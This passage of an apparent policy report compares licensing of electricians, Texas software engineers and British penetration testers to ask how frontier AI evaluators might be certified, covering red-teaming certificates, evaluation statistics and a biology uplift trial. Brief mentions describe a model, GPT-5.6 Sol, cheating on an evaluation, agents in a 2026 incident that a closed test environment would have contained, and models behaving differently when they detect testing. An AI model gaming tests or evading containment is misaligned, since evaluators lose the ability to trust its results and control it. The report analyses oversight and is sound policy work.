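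Both accounts come from critics of licensing, who attribute the electrocutions to do-it-yourself work. Other explanations are possible. A rural area may have few electricians and also more farm machinery working near overhead lines, which can electrocute people who have done no electrical work. Evidence that householders had done the faulty wiring themselves would make the case much stronger.

Carroll and Gaston's result is compatible with Kleiner and Park's, because a licence could leave electricians' own injuries unchanged while making their customers less safe. Carroll and Gaston's study also addresses exclusion more directly than the others do, since the harm would come from keeping people out of the trade, however good the training or the exam. If licensed AI evaluators were scarce, developers could similarly rely on weaker tests of their own.

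### Reviews of safety research

In an earlier systematic review of randomised trials of workplace safety training, published in 2012, Robson and her colleagues found strong evidence that training changed workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. The Ontario results fit this pattern fairly well, with clear changes in reported habits and a smaller, less certain change in injuries.

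*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a broader review. It included 100 studies of 120 safety measures, from training courses to new machinery and laws. Only 16 were randomised trials, while another 30 compared groups before and after a change and 54 used a series of measurements over time. The search ended in July 2015, too early to include the Ontario evaluation. Dyreborg and colleagues rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

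The review judged measures by their effect on injuries or a close proxy for them, so higher test scores were not enough to show that training worked. Safety training had little effect without other measures to support it. Laws and enforcement helped modestly, but even a modest effect can prevent many accidents when a law covers a whole industry. The evidence on certification systems, which the review grouped with audits as "soft regulation", was too limited for a firm conclusion.

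Engineering controls worked best, particularly when they did not depend on a worker's decision to use them. A guardrail protects even a tired, hurried or badly trained worker, while a harness works only if the worker puts it on properly and clips it to a sound anchor. The closest equivalent to a guardrail in AI evaluation is a test environment with no route to the open internet. It would have contained the agents in AISI's 2026 incident whatever the staff knew, but it would not help an evaluator notice a dangerous ability that a test had missed.

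## Software engineers: a licence without an agreed body of knowledge

A licence can affect safety only if the people who do dangerous work have to get one. In June 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineering as a separate discipline, but hardly anyone who wrote dangerous software had to apply. A national examination began in 2013 and ended six years later because so few people took it.

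Opponents of the licence argued that nobody knew enough about safe software to examine people on it. AI evaluation faces the same objection, so it matters whether that was why the licence failed.

### How Texas licensed programmers

*What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), written by a former executive director of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers, explains the board's rules for licensing software engineers. There was no software examination, so the board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 if their engineering degree was accredited) and nine references, five from licensed engineers. If an examination were introduced, passing it would reduce the experience requirement by eight years.

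Texas law defined engineering as work that requires an engineering education. Software for machinery or power systems met the definition, but most business software did not. The law also contained an "industrial exemption" for people who worked only for their full-time employer, on its facilities or on products it made.

| Who | Licence needed in Texas? |
|---|---|
| An employee who writes the software for her company's heart pacemakers | No, because of the industrial exemption |
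| A consultant who writes the same software under contract | Yes |
| A consultant who writes accounting software | No, but he must not call it engineering |
| A full-time federal employee who writes control software | No, because of a separate exemption |

Two professors reviewed the results of licensing after four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. They had been sceptical from the start, and had feared that licensing would make universities standardise their courses. They found "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about licensing, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. The professors did rename their course from "software engineering" to "software construction".

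### Two societies and one guide

The Texas board asked the two main computing societies, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), to help develop an examination. The societies were already working on a guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, or SWEBOK. In *The Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, Bourque, Dupuis and colleagues (1999) argued that nobody could validate a licensing examination without broad consensus on what the discipline contained. They wanted the guide to cover what a graduate with four years of work experience should study for such an examination. Their draft had ten subject areas, including design, testing and maintenance.

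ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had become too closely associated with the licence. The IEEE Computer Society continued work on the guide. The current edition has 18 subject areas, according to the society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* page, and a fifth version is under way. Software security became a separate area only in the 2024 edition.

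Experts may still disagree about a body of knowledge after a guide to it has been published. In *SWEBOK Problems, Part 2*, Kaner attacked the 2003 draft guide's claim to consensus. He was a lawyer and software testing expert who had sat on an ACM task force on licensing, so he was hardly neutral, but his examples were specific. The draft said programmers should begin testing individual pieces of a program once the code was quite mature. In test-driven development, which Kaner considered the most important advance in testing for 30 years, programmers write each test before the code it checks. An examiner who marked from the guide could have failed a candidate for using the newer method.

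### The argument against a licence

The Texas board wanted to protect the public. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, ACM's council therefore began by reasoning that a test would have to identify people whose programs would never endanger anyone. An ACM panel concluded that nobody knew how to devise such a test. An expert can check a building's design against a building code, but no such code existed for programs.

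No examination in any trade could meet that standard. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson (2002) made a more practical case. They had chaired an ACM task force on safety-critical software, meaning software whose errors could cause unacceptable losses.

Knight and Leveson objected first to the general engineering examination, an eight-hour test that candidates had to pass before taking any specialist paper. It covered subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time that students needed for computing. Candidates could choose a specialist subject for the afternoon session, but software was not an option because a subject needed at least 100 accredited university departments to qualify. Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the United States.

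The examiners had switched entirely to multiple choice because candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions had brought legal challenges. Each question needed one correct answer and several demonstrably wrong ones. Knight and Leveson doubted that anyone could test skill in safety-critical software that way. Examiners also took about three years to update an exam paper, and most states issued licences for life.

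Their objection about knowledge was narrower than the council's. The SWEBOK team had deliberately left out of its guide the specialist knowledge that safety-critical systems require, such as how to build real-time software. The guide was therefore least useful for examining the engineers whose mistakes could kill people. Researchers had also done little to test software engineering techniques scientifically, so even a technique that most experts recommended might not make programs safer.

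ACM's council feared that supporting a licence would mislead people into thinking that experts knew how to assure public safety. Some people in the crane industry later had a similar worry. So few people held the software licence that nobody could test whether the council was right.

Knight and Leveson also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. If licensing changed that, juries and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good practice. This would matter less in a field with clear standards that courts could apply.

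### Someone to answer for the work

Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, thought it irrelevant that a licence could not guarantee safety, since a college degree guarantees nothing either and people still value it. He expected licensing to make the field organise its knowledge and to reduce the chance that incompetent people would build dangerous systems. He also warned that if computing professionals refused to help, people who understood software less well would write the rules.

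Others argued that the public needed somebody to hold responsible. Laplante (2011), in *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, imagined a young entrepreneur who writes software in his basement for a hot-pizza vending machine. A larger company buys the design, and a software error makes a machine explode, badly burning two people. It is unclear who is to blame. A licensed engineer who had approved the software would have staked his reputation and livelihood on it, and Laplante thought this personal risk led to better decisions. He accepted that licensed engineers would still make harmful mistakes.

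This argument does not depend on a complete body of knowledge, because an engineer can be held responsible for skipping a well-known check even if nobody can list every check that a safe program needs. It also does not require a licence for every programmer. Knight and Leveson noted that when a state has to approve the design of a road or building, only the person who authorises the design needs a licence, however many others worked on it.

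Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, proposed that licensing bodies specify what software engineers must be able to do instead of what they must know. He thought attempts to list the required knowledge would fail because developers disagreed about what was important and much of the material became irrelevant within a few years. His proposal is close to the ISO standard's definition of competence, but examiners would still have to agree on what counts as good work.

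### The national examination

In 2008 the Texas board and three engineering bodies asked the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes examinations for state licensing boards, to create a national software engineering examination. One of the sponsors, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argued that states should regulate the people responsible for critical software, such as the software used in power grids and emergency dispatch. Texas stopped issuing its own software licences in 2009 to wait for the new examination.

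*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) described the job analysis. A panel of software professionals listed tasks and topics, and the organisers emailed a survey to 4,386 working addresses. The 323 people who completed it rated how important each item was for a newly licensed engineer who had to protect the public. Of the 48 knowledge topics, 44 averaged at least 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

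A committee then planned 80 questions, including 14 on requirements (what the software has to do) and 10 on testing. On average, survey respondents would have given safety, security and privacy about a tenth of the marks, but the committee raised this to 12 questions, or 15%.

Certifiers could therefore build an examination despite the dispute over SWEBOK. The survey suggests that practitioners broadly agreed on which topics mattered, although only 7% of those invited replied, and many of the invitees' addresses came from engineering societies and the Texas board. The survey could not show that people who did well on those topics wrote safer software.

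Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require the licence from 2013 and the rest to follow eventually. According to Laplante, 21 people registered for the first sitting of the examination in April 2013. NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings, and 19 people registered for the sixth. NCEES rules require a review when an examination has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The reviewers considered the low numbers and the prospects for attracting more candidates, and recommended ending the examination. The last sitting was in April 2019.

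### Why so few people took it

The industrial exemption, which most states had in some form, explains much of the low demand for licences. Engineers evidently don't seek a licence they don't need, even when their field has a settled body of knowledge. Electrical engineers had a much older examination and a better-established discipline, but Knight and Leveson reported that only about 10% of them held a licence in 2001. The figure was about 40% for civil engineers, who more often serve the public directly or sign designs that a state agency must approve.

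But software engineers were far less interested in getting a licence than electrical engineers were. Laplante quoted official figures showing that there were about 910,000 software engineers in 2008. On average, 16 took the examination each year, while more than 2,000 would have had to pass it each year for 10% of software engineers to obtain a licence at some point in a 40-year career.

The general engineering test probably deterred some candidates. IEEE-USA, another sponsor, called it an obstacle because many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered. It advised those ready for the general test to take the computer engineering examination instead, which includes software for embedded systems. Some potential candidates may have done so all along.

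Britain's experience suggests that removing this obstacle would not have been enough. Software engineers there could become chartered engineers based on their education, training, experience and a technical interview. In a note published with Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge reported that only a small minority had done so after almost a decade. Employers did not ask for chartered status, and he knew of no extra pay for holding it.

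The lack of an agreed body of knowledge probably contributed to the examination's closure too. Nobody could show that licensed people wrote better software, so employers had little reason to pay for a licence and legislators had little reason to require one. The size of this effect is a guess, because there seems to be no survey of engineers who decided against the examination. The lack of work that required a licence still explains the closure better, because the examiners managed to write a test but few people took it. If the law had required thousands of people to take it, ACM's doubts about whether it measured anything useful would have mattered much more.

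Parnas similarly wrote that any progress on licensing software developers was almost inconsequential without "demand-side legislation", which reserves certain products or services for licensed people. Protecting a job title is weaker. Engineers Canada maintains that anyone in Canada who claims to be an engineer needs a licence, but a company can avoid such a rule by advertising for a "developer".

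### From building AI to testing it

Some of the same people now want to license those who build AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the licensing standards of professional engineers. Such a rule would not cover most employees of AI companies unless states also narrowed the industrial exemption.

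Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, went further and proposed that only licensed engineers should be allowed to build AI. She answered the objection that the field has no agreed standards by arguing that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. She also welcomed the malpractice suits that Knight and Leveson feared, because courts would judge engineers by their profession's customary standards, which engineers could also cite when refusing an employer's unsafe demand. This works only if custom is a good guide, which it was not in AISI's 2026 incident.

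These proposals concern builders, whereas evaluators examine systems that others have made. A builder's licence would imply that the holder can produce safe systems, which ACM thought no examination could establish. A certified evaluator would claim only that she can test a model competently and report her findings accurately.

Competence in testing is also hard to define. Kaner complained that the SWEBOK draft described testing as comparing a program with its specified behaviour, when testers often explore a program to find out what it does. He also imagined a spreadsheet program that correctly adds 2 and 3 but takes five hours. A tester who checked only the sum would pass it, much as an evaluator who checked only final answers would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

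The industrial exemption would cause particular trouble if lawmakers copied it into a licence for AI evaluators. Staff at an outside organisation such as METR might need the licence because they test other companies' models. A developer's own evaluators would be exempt, although they are usually the first to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

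## Security testers and the first AI red-teaming certificates

Few people took the American software engineering examination because few needed to pass it. Britain does not license penetration testers either, but its government and financial regulators reserve certain work for certified people, which gives testers a reason to qualify.

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the flaws before a real attacker finds them. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, compares the service to a doctor's check for high blood pressure. Penetration testing resembles AI red-teaming because testers in both imitate an adversary.

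### How Britain qualifies testers and their firms

The NCSC runs CHECK, a scheme that approves firms to test systems for central government, public bodies and critical infrastructure. Other organisations may hire any tester they like. Several other bodies help decide who can do CHECK work.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NCSC | Approves firms for CHECK and registers their testers |
| CREST, a nonprofit | Examines individual testers and accredits testing companies |
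| The Cyber Scheme | Offers an alternative to CREST's examinations |
| UK Cyber Security Council | Sets the standards for professional titles |
| Licensed professional bodies, such as BCS | Handle applications for the titles |

According to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025), a tester who wants to lead CHECK tests must pass the organisation's team leader examination or an equivalent before she can apply for the Council's "Principal" title. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, a guide by the testing firm Pen Test Partners, explains that she must then submit evidence of her experience, ethics and professional development. CHECK team leaders also need security clearance, a permanent job with a CHECK firm and a record of satisfactory work with customers. Junior team members need a lower title, "Practitioner".

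NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* reduced the weight given to examinations in November 2024, when it replaced a list of approved examinations with the Council's titles. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives the deadlines as March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for members. American crane regulators made a similar change in 2018, when they required employers to assess operators who already held a certificate.

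The firm has to qualify too. It needs at least one team leader, a government-backed certificate for the security of its own systems, and two recent test reports by its proposed leader. For each test it names one leader, who is accountable for the team's actions and advice and signs off the report. The role is similar to a diving supervisor's.

CHECK also requires a firm to tell its client if a requested test will not help the client understand its weaknesses. If the client insists, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in its report. The report must also list any client restrictions that affected the test. A similar rule for AI evaluators would require them to record any access a developer had refused.

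The NCSC receives most CHECK reports and randomly samples firms' work to see whether it still meets the standard. But the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns that the agency has not assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as the systems that run industrial plant. Buyers who need that expertise have to verify it themselves.

### A practical examination with known answers

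CREST offers a certificate for people who test networks and operating systems. It has no entry requirements, but it is set at the level of someone with at least five or six years' experience.

| Part | Time | Marks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 hour | 60 | Knowledge |
| Written scenario | 2 hours | 120 | Risk analysis and report writing |
| Practical | 3 hours | 180 | Finding flaws in a network built for the examination |

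Candidates need two-thirds of the marks in each part, so a skilled attacker who writes poor reports will fail. CREST's assessors mark the written scenario by hand, and a computer marks the practical. Computer marking is possible because the examiners built the network and know where its flaws are. It avoids the differences in judgement that arise when an examiner watches a firefighter or a crane operator.

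A candidate can pass the practical without scoring any marks in its largest section. That section is worth 60 marks and the other four are worth 30 each, so full marks in those four add up to the 120 needed to pass. The Massachusetts breathing apparatus test makes some steps compulsory, so candidates cannot make up for failing them by doing well elsewhere.

The syllabus covers known types of vulnerability, so passing is weaker evidence that the candidate could discover a flaw nobody has described. The difficulty is greater for AI evaluators because, although an examiner can plant a flaw in a network, not even the developer has a complete list of what a frontier model can do.

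CREST redesigned the examination in 2024. CREST (2024) said in a presentation that one of its aims was an examination that a skilled and prepared person could pass first time. The old practical lasted six hours and took place in hotels, where candidates used their own laptops and tools. Candidates now take it in commercial test centres on a machine that CREST supplies, though they can upload files beforehand. Standard equipment makes scores easier to compare, but professionals normally work with tools they have chosen and set up themselves.

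The certificate lasts three years, according to candidate notes that CREST (2021) issued before the redesign. HSE's diving certificates, by contrast, never expire. CHECK also requires firms to make sure that every team leader attends at least two NCSC events a year.

### Tests of banks

Financial regulators use certified testers in a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that regulators have used it since 2014 to see how well important financial firms withstand cyber attacks. A regulator usually asks for the test. The firm then hires one provider to work out who might attack it and how, and another to carry out realistic attacks on its live systems. Only a small group at the firm knows about the test, so it also shows whether the firm's security staff notice an intruder. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average.

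The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires a testing company to be accredited and to employ people with particular CREST certificates. One certificate is for managing simulated attacks, including the risk to working systems, and another is for carrying them out. Certified individuals sign off all the major work. Requiring both accreditation and certificates makes it harder for an accredited company to give the job to someone incompetent. A bank must tell the regulator if it suspects that its provider is using underqualified staff for important work.

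The bank chooses its testers, which could tempt them to be lenient. The Bank of England therefore makes each side responsible for reporting the other's misconduct. Testers should tell the regulator if the bank leaves vulnerable systems out of the test, warns its security staff about the test, manipulates the final report or presses for a favourable result. If testers manipulate the process, the bank must report them to CREST, which can investigate them under its code of conduct.

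Under CBEST, the regulator can also demand every draft the testers write. No regulator had that right over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's staff had to approve. A similar rule would be useful in AI evaluation even without an examination for evaluators.

### The leaked examination notes

In August 2020, several hundred files appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the branding of NCC Group, a British security firm and CREST member, and contained notes on CREST's exams. One was billed as a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

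CREST at first said that the leak did not affect its current examinations, but it updated them as a precaution. It also appointed an investigator from outside the security industry. The chair of CREST's British arm was a director at NCC Group and took no part in the investigation. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and identified 25 files of concern among about 400. They included "brain dumps", which candidates had put together from memory after sitting the examination.

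CREST concluded in August 2021 that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer, but did not expel it. NCC Group (2021) stated that there was no evidence that it had known of or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* adds that nobody established who had posted the files.

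The finding that nobody benefited is hard to check. The investigator was looking for signs of cheating six or more years after the breaches. CREST refused to publish his full report because witnesses had spoken in confidence, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). The panel that considered the report and made recommendations came from CREST's executive, which the testing companies elect. The panel's members were well placed to understand the breaches, but they were also NCC Group's peers. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry needed stronger ways to hold individuals, companies and certifiers to account.

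CREST imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group. It also promised members clearer guidance on acceptable training and began requiring them to make declarations about their training material when they applied for accreditation.

Leaks do more damage to penetration-testing examinations than to most others. Massachusetts can publish its 19 steps for putting on breathing apparatus because a candidate who has memorised them still has to perform them in 75 seconds. But a penetration tester who already knows where the flaw is can skip searching for it, and searching is the skill that matters most. Security examiners therefore have to keep their material secret and replace it often, and examiners of AI evaluators would probably have to do the same.

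CREST can now replace exam content more easily because its new platform creates a fresh network for each candidate and reduces the work of releasing new content. But CREST attributed the redesign to the pandemic and a demand for modernisation, not to the leak.

### Whether certified testers find more flaws

The NCSC's buyer's guide lists what the agency checks but contains no figures on how many flaws certified testers find or miss. The agency keeps the results of its quality checks confidential. In 13 CBEST tests, testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test, according to a commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*. This suggests that the testers were capable or the banks were vulnerable. Without results from uncertified testers on the same systems, the figure cannot show whether certification made a difference.

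The effect of certification should be easier to measure here than in diving or firefighting, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for an accident. They could plant flaws in a copy of a system, give certified and uncertified testers the same amount of time, and count the flaws each group found.

They could even estimate how many flaws testers miss in a real system, where nobody knows the total, by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams test the system separately, and then

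N ≈ (a × b) / c

where a and b are the numbers of flaws that each team finds, c is the number that both find and N is the estimated total. Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all of them, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

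The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Certification could make this worse, because testers who studied the same syllabus may miss the same flaws. A client who hires two certified teams might then see their results agree and conclude too readily that few flaws remain.

### AI tools and the examinations

AI now does a good deal of testers' work. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a CREST survey of 26 firms that offer realistic attack exercises like those in CBEST. Of these firms, 81% used AI for more than experiments, and 65% expected it to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about control let AI carry out tests autonomously. CREST's earlier research, which Simpson (2026) summarised in March, found that firms used AI mainly for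 reporting, reconnaissance and analysis, and relied on people for the riskier stages.

CREST has responded mainly by adding to its standards for companies. In July 2026 it opened an accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing, covering areas such as governance, oversight and transparency. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it and notes that the module is optional.

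Some certifiers have also changed their examinations. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, has mapped where AI appears across more than 50 areas of its examinations, according to *Adapting cybersecurity certification for AI integration* (Milburn, 2026). It updates its examinations every three years, which is slow for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

OffSec, an American security training company, strongly encourages candidates to use AI chatbots in its new AI red-teaming examination, because using AI well is part of what the examination assesses. Most of its other examinations forbid them.

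Letting candidates use a chatbot makes the examination more like the job, but makes the results harder to interpret. A pass shows what the candidate could do with a particular chatbot. If the chatbot found most of the flaws, the examiner may learn little about whether the candidate would notice one it missed. An examination without AI would test only the candidate's own ability, but much of it might cover tasks she would use AI for at work.

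### Certificates in AI red-teaming

Private certifiers already sell certificates in AI red-teaming, while the British government pursues the plan for an AI assurance profession in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Learn Prompting, a company that teaches people to use AI, sells one of the cheaper ones, the *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*. The company advertises a practical online exam that candidates complete within 24 hours. One attempt costs $299, and a package with a recorded course and two attempts costs $1,199.

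The examination covers jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), prompt injection (slipping it instructions that redirect its behaviour) and defences against both. Learn Prompting sets the standard, teaches the course and awards the certificate, a combination that ISO's draft standard allows only under controls.

OffSec's certificate, OSAI+, is closer to traditional penetration testing. OffSec says the course and examination together cost at least $1,749 and suit people who already have security experience. Candidates have 24 proctored hours to break into a simulated company network that contains AI systems, then another 24 hours to submit a report. OffSec writes the standard itself. Neither OffSec nor Learn Prompting names an outside accreditor on the page where it sells its certificate.

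Everyone who passes OffSec's examination receives two credentials. According to OffSec, the "OSAI+" designation lapses after three years unless the holder completes further education, but the plain "OSAI" certificate never expires. A permanent certificate makes no allowance for the pace of technical change, which certifiers are supposed to consider under the ISO draft. An "OSAI" certificate earned in 2026 will still be valid in 2036, although it shows only that the holder could attack the AI systems of 2026.

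EC-Council sells a rival to OSAI+, according to *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300)*, a comparison by the training company Securium Academy. ISTQB, which certifies software testers, also offers an AI exam. It has 40 multiple-choice questions, lasts an hour and has a pass mark of 65%, according to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*. An exam in this format cannot show whether a candidate can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

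CREST certifies firms rather than individuals for this work. Its Security Testing of AI accreditation, launched in the second half of 2026, covers a provider's methods, quality controls and staff competence, according to IoT Insider. A firm must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) reports that four firms had qualified by November.

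CREST's scheme covers the whole product around a model, including its data sources, its tools and the other systems it can reach. A bank needs this kind of test if it wants to know whether a customer could trick its chatbot into revealing someone else's account. Frontier AI evaluators have some of the same tasks, but also several that are not advertised as part of the two practical certificates.

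| Evaluator's task | In the advertised content of AIRTP+ or OSAI+? |
|---|---|
| Get past a model's safeguards | Yes |
| Take control of an AI agent by manipulating what it reads | Yes |
| Draw out a model's full ability in a field such as biology | No |
| Judge whether its answers would really help someone make a weapon | No |
| Support a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability | No |

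Either certificate would be relevant to someone who tests safeguards. She might get a model to answer a forbidden question about a virus, but she would still need a biologist to tell her whether the answer was actually dangerous.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability also requires a different kind of evidence. A penetration tester can prove that a system is vulnerable by breaking into it once, and an examiner can award marks for each flaw the tester finds. An evaluator who reports that a model falls below a danger threshold has to argue that better prompts, better tools or more computing power would not have changed the result. An examiner could mark that argument only if they knew how much testing effort is enough.

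Certifiers of AI security have something closer to an agreed syllabus. EXIN, another certification company, built its AI Security Professional certificate on the OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to securing AI systems. EXIN's *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* credits the guide to more than 165 practitioners and reports that it feeds into an international standard. EXIN sets no entry requirements, and it wants privacy officers and risk analysts, as well as engineers, to take the examination. Its syllabus covers attacks such as tampering with training data or stealing a model, which threaten the organisation that runs the system. A model that works as intended could pass all these security tests and still be able to help a customer make a biological weapon.

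## What is unsettled about testing frontier AI

Evaluators of frontier AI agree on enough methods to set a written exam, including roughly how many questions a test needs and how to report an uncertain result. They disagree about the matters an examiner would most want to ask about: whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do, whether a high score indicates danger outside the test, and whether the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of testing.

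### What governments have agreed to recommend

In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide covers computer-graded tests that use questions someone else has already written.

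The guide covers the part of an evaluator's job that is easiest to standardise, which was the first thing ten governments could agree on. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and the interpretation of results. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was a test of an agent, and the hardest part was interpreting the results. Evaluators do have advice on some of the omitted subjects. For agents, the network refers readers to protocols by METR and others, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members will focus particularly on agents next.

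*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, outlines a possible international standard that would define terms and help organisations choose an approach. The standard would not prescribe methods, because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization". NIST planned to put particular methods in an appendix, partly because some were immature. Its staff had also noticed that AI researchers use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with its use in other fields. NIST has drafted more detailed guidance on automated tests, and the network built on that guidance.

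### Questions an examiner could mark

The network's guide would supply a fair number of exam questions.

| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The test questions are on a public website. What could go wrong? | The model may have trained on them, which would inflate its score |
| Grading | An AI model marks the answers. How do you check its marking? | Compare a representative sample with human marking |
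| Cheating | A score looks surprisingly high. What do you do? | Read the transcripts for shortcuts, such as answers left in the test environment |
| Secure handling | The task does not need the internet. Should the model have it? | No |
| Records | What do you keep besides the average score? | Full logs, the model version and every setting |
| Reporting | What belongs beside the score? | A measure of uncertainty, and any remark by the model that it suspected a test |

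Statistics would supply more. Suppose that one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 68. The standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions. Here it comes to about 0.068, so the 95% confidence interval for the second model's lead runs from about −5 to 21 percentage points. The test cannot show which model is better. A candidate might then have to work out how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The answer is about 560, or fewer if she compares the models question by question.

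Evaluators also agree that the questions used to choose a prompt should not produce the final score. For example, a model's true score might be 50% with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score by about five points in either direction. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will be about 59%, and an evaluator who reports it will overstate the model's ability by nine points. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but calls this split a rule of thumb. An examiner could reasonably test candidates on the principle without requiring these percentages.

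The network also warns that automating a test can lead evaluators to measure whatever a computer can score. An examination for evaluators could have a similar problem, since a question about sample size is much easier to mark than a question about judgement.

### How much effort is enough

An evaluator who sees a model fail every time can still put a limit on how often it would succeed. If it fails n independent attempts, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for its success rate is

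1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the upper limit on its success rate is about 5%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators would agree on that figure, but it applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test. With better tools or more computing power, the same model might succeed half the time.

The limit may also be less reassuring than it looks. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 55% chance of failing all 60 test attempts, yet someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A hacker may retry quickly and at little expense, whereas each failure in a biology laboratory can take days and use up materials. The evaluator therefore needs to know something about the attacker before deciding how many attempts to make.

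Evaluators have no agreed point at which to stop testing. The network asks them to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result, which lets a reader judge the effort afterwards. But it lists as open questions whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice and what an evaluator with little money should do first. Suppose two candidates each had a week to test a model, and one spent it improving the prompts while the other gave the model more computing power. An examiner could mark their record-keeping, but couldn't tell which of them had stopped too soon without knowing what the model could really do, which is what the test was meant to find out.

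### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a test that draws out a model's full ability may not predict harm. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work by hand.

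Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, where nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

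Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Other measures were more favourable to AI.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can the models answer expert questions about laboratory work? | Yes, better than experts on several benchmarks |
| Did AI help novices complete all three tasks? | No detectable difference |
| Did it help them grow cells? | 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance |
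| Did it help them get further? | Probably; the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps |
| How much would it help with a typical task of this kind? | About 1.4 times the success rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 |

Several things could explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some of the difficulty was physical, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

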